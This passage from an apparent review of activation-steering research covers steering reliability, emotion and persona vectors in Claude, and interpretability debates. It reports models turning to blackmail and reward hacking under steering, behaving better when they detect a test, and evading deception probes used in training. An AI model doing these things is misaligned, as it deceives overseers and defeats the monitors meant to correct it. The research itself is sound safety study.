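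A vector's effect on multiple-choice scores can also differ from its effect on what the model writes. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for two Llama-2 models on open-ended questions, and judges scored the replies from 0 to 10. The refusal vector greatly improved the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusal in free replies (−0.13, interval includes zero). The sycophancy vector raised sycophancy in free replies by 1.11, although its multiple-choice effect was −0.48.

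### How reliably steering carries over

Early enthusiasm for steering vectors faded after studies in 2024 and 2025 found that their effects varied greatly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) summarises this work, noting that success depends on the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer, and that even moderate changes in the inputs can reduce it. The paper then looks for ways to predict success from the activations used to build a vector. Across model families, success correlated with simple measures of how well the positive and negative examples separate, even after the study controlled for other likely explanations.

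Braun et al. had similarly found that steering vectors worked better when the individual differences between paired prompts pointed in similar directions. They tested one model, Llama-2-7B, on 36 multiple-choice datasets.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between the size of the difference in activations and the success of steering. This seems to contradict the results above, but a large average difference does not guarantee good separation. For example, if one behaviour has an average difference of 10 units with a standard deviation of 20, and another has an average difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the first difference is five times as large but only an eighth as large relative to the spread. The study also measured success by how strongly the steered replies showed the trait, not by how much steering had increased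 it, so behaviours that a model shows without steering would have scored well with almost any vector.

Measures of separation can help researchers discard bad vectors before use. However, they cannot reveal a failure like that of v′ on the story, because they are based only on the examples used to construct the vector.

Steering works outside multiple-choice tests. *Beyond Multiple Choice* reports that it effectively controlled the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of news summaries, though high steering strengths consistently made the summaries worse. Two steering methods can change a concept equally but have different side effects. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* traces these differences in seven models to whether a method changes an activation's angle or its length. The angle carried most of the information about concepts, but the length affected how stable the steered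 model was.

Different vectors may also fail on the same prompts, since the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues studied acted through largely the same circuits. Holding all attention scores fixed reduced the vectors' effect by only 8.83 percent, so they mostly changed the information that attention heads passed on, not where the heads attended. If several vectors depend on the same components, a prompt that disables those components should defeat them all. However, Cheng and colleagues found this overlap for one behaviour at one layer, and vectors that share a circuit on the tested prompts can still have different side effects on other prompts.

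### Steered states that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, no prompt can put the unsteered model into the internal state that steering produces. This matters because people often treat a steered model as a guide to what the unsteered model might do.

Prompts are discrete and can be numbered, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points would almost certainly not land exactly on another.

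To make this precise, let Θ be the network's weights, r̃ the steered activation on one prompt, and r′ the ordinary activation on another. The proof considers

g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − r̃(Θ)‖²,

which is zero only if the two activations are identical. This function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability 0. Mishra and colleagues therefore need to find only one set of weights for which g is not zero, and they construct one. Since there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the probability of any coincidence is still 0.

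They prove this first for random vectors and then for difference-of-means vectors, which depend on the same weights as the activations. They also show that even when a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the activations at the next token almost surely differ.

The proofs assume smooth activation functions, initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient steps in training. The examples used to compute a difference-of-means vector must also vary in length and wording. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers. The experiments gave similar results in a model with heavily rounded weights, but the theorem does not cover that case.

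Exact equality is a very strict requirement. Adding a random vector of length one billionth would also produce a state that no prompt can reach exactly, and nobody would expect it to change the reply. The theorem therefore does not show that steered states are unusual in any way that matters. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether a prompt could come close to one.

Their experiments give some evidence of how far steered activations are from those that prompts produce. They tested two steering vectors, one for refusal and one for an "evil" persona, on ten prompts each in three models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm called SipIt recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on every steered prompt, where even the closest match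 was far away. When the researchers accepted the closest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model then gave its ordinary reply. The search covered only prompts of the same length as the original.

Longer prompts sometimes led a Llama model to behave much as it did under steering, but the activations they produced were even further from the steered ones. This supports the warning against equating steering with prompting, since similar behaviour came from different internal states. It also limits what the theorem implies about behaviour, because a prompt may still get the same reply as a state that no prompt can produce.

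Safety tests that use steering can give different results from tests that use prompts. One Llama model that its developers had trained to resist attacks complied with none of 572 harmful requests under a prompt-based attack, but with 91 percent under steering. In six other models, the prompt-based attack succeeded on 77 to more than 99 percent of requests. Success with steering is therefore a reason to look for a corresponding weakness to prompts, but only tests with prompts can show whether the weakness exists.

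### Steering emotions in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed uses of steering as causal evidence by an AI company. The researchers claim that representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

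The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also projected out the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. They acknowledge that the vectors probably still reflect some accidental features of the stories.

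Several checks did not involve steering. In one, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varied between prompts. Activations along the emotion vectors changed as the dose became dangerous, which a response to emotional vocabulary alone would not explain. The network's activations therefore vary along these directions on ordinary inputs, which is necessary if the vectors are part of its normal mechanism.

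The main causal test measured how steering changed the model's preferences among 64 activities. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used for chess players. They then steered the model on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a steered activity that the model had chosen half the time over an unsteered one would then be chosen about 77 percent of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15 percent with the "hostile" vector.

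They repeated this with 35 vectors. An emotion's natural correlation with preference predicted its steering effect well (r = 0.85). This is much better evidence than a single successful vector, because the two measurements could easily have failed to match. A general disturbance of the network would not explain why some vectors raised the scores and others lowered them.

The result still doesn't show that 35 separate emotion concepts influence preferences. Let p be a direction for pleasantness, and write each emotion vector as

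vᵢ = aᵢp + rᵢ,

where rᵢ is whatever is specific to that emotion. If only p affects the choices, both the natural correlation and the steering effect will increase with aᵢ, and the two will agree across all 35 vectors. This is a realistic possibility, since Sofroniew and colleagues found that pleasantness was one of the two main dimensions of their emotion vectors. Removing p from every vector and repeating the experiment would test it.

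They also report that steering towards desperation made blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) more likely, while steering towards calm made both less likely. According to The Decoder, the steered model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning looked methodical and unemotional. A monitor that reads activations might therefore catch something that a text monitor would miss.

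Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using the vectors to monitor models, but steering experiments cannot show how often such a monitor would be right. The vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as those of the assistant, so a story about a desperate person could set off an alarm. The "angry" vector was also active when the model refused harmful requests, which developers want it to do. Judging a monitor requires measuring how often it raises false alarms and misses real cases in ordinary conversations.

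### Personas, learned features and awareness of testing

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) extend the same approach to character traits with persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method takes a plain-language description of a trait, automatically generates contrasting replies, and computes a difference-of-means vector from them. Developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait, including one that later training introduced by accident, or measure activations along it to monitor the trait.

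A persona vector is a difference of means, so it can include features that regularly accompany the trait. Subtracting an "evil" vector might remove a hostile tone and leave harmful advice in place. A developer can check for this by scoring tone and advice separately, without knowing how the vector works. Using the vector to monitor the model after further training also assumes that the trait still appears along the same direction.

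OpenAI researchers used steering to test features learned by a sparse autoencoder. They selected the 100 features that contributed most to the difference between misaligned and aligned replies, then steered with individual features, suppressing them in a misaligned model or strengthening them in a separate model. Using both interventions gives evidence about whether a feature is necessary as well as sufficient for misalignment, but two features with related labels, such as "outrage" and "immoral", may both pass because of a direction they share.

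Researchers also use steering to study models that recognise when they are being tested. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's results, Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but gave more when researchers steered it to suppress its awareness of the test. In one trial, 8 percent of its behaviour was misaligned. The natural interpretation is that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

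The vector might instead have suppressed caution as well as awareness. Random-direction controls would not distinguish between these explanations. A more informative test would apply the vector to prompts that the model already takes to be real. The vector should have little effect on those prompts if it only removes awareness, but should increase unsafe behaviour if it also weakens caution.

Developers can use the result without knowing which explanation is right, because either one is a reason to distrust the low rate in standard tests. But the 8 percent is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because a steered model may differ from one that is simply unaware of a test.

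### Whether useful interventions need an explanation

The work on test awareness has become a standard example for researchers who think interpretability can be useful without a full explanation. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains why the Google DeepMind interpretability team moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now chooses measurable tasks that stand in for safety goals and judges methods by how well they perform on them. Nanda points out that simple steering did better than more complex methods in the work on Claude.

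*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complicated methods only if these fail. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also want to judge research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability, though they see a place for exploratory work.

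Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that if developers do not know why a fix works, they cannot tell when it will stop working. He compares relying on such a fix to repairing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. Understanding should also help when behaviour cannot distinguish between hypotheses, for example when a model might be hiding its aims, and it may still apply to future models very different from current ones.

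In the example of the emails and the story, the ambitious researcher would find the unit that produces casual dialogue and reject v′. The pragmatic researcher could also reject v′ by including fiction in the tests. An explanation is most valuable when nobody would think of the right test, or when nobody can run it because the relevant model or situation does not exist yet.

Explanations may not provide this help. The small XOR network had thousands of explanations that fitted its behaviour, and choosing one of them would not make its predictions reliable. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* similarly objects that being certain of an answer about a network requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it, which self-repair makes difficult in practice. Leo Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.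 The essay points to progress on weaker measures, including circuits with only about six neurons and attention channels, though these come from models trained specifically to be easier to interpret.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the pragmatic approach can also produce false discoveries if its tests of usefulness have no null comparison and no estimate of uncertainty. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon.) The NormBank vectors would have looked very useful on the original multiple-choice test, even when compared with random vectors. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that judging interpretability by the same measures as simpler methods favours whatever raises the score, so work that mainly produces understanding may be abandoned.

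The disagreement is sharpest over monitors that developers also use in training. If training penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model can improve its score by becoming more honest or by representing deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. Another commenter on Leo Gao's essay expects this problem to limit pragmatic methods and hopes that deeper understanding will be harder to evade. Nanda, who told 80,000 Hours that simple probes work well, argues for combining several methods so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. Combining methods helps only if they have different weaknesses, and two probes trained on the same examples may well miss the same cases.
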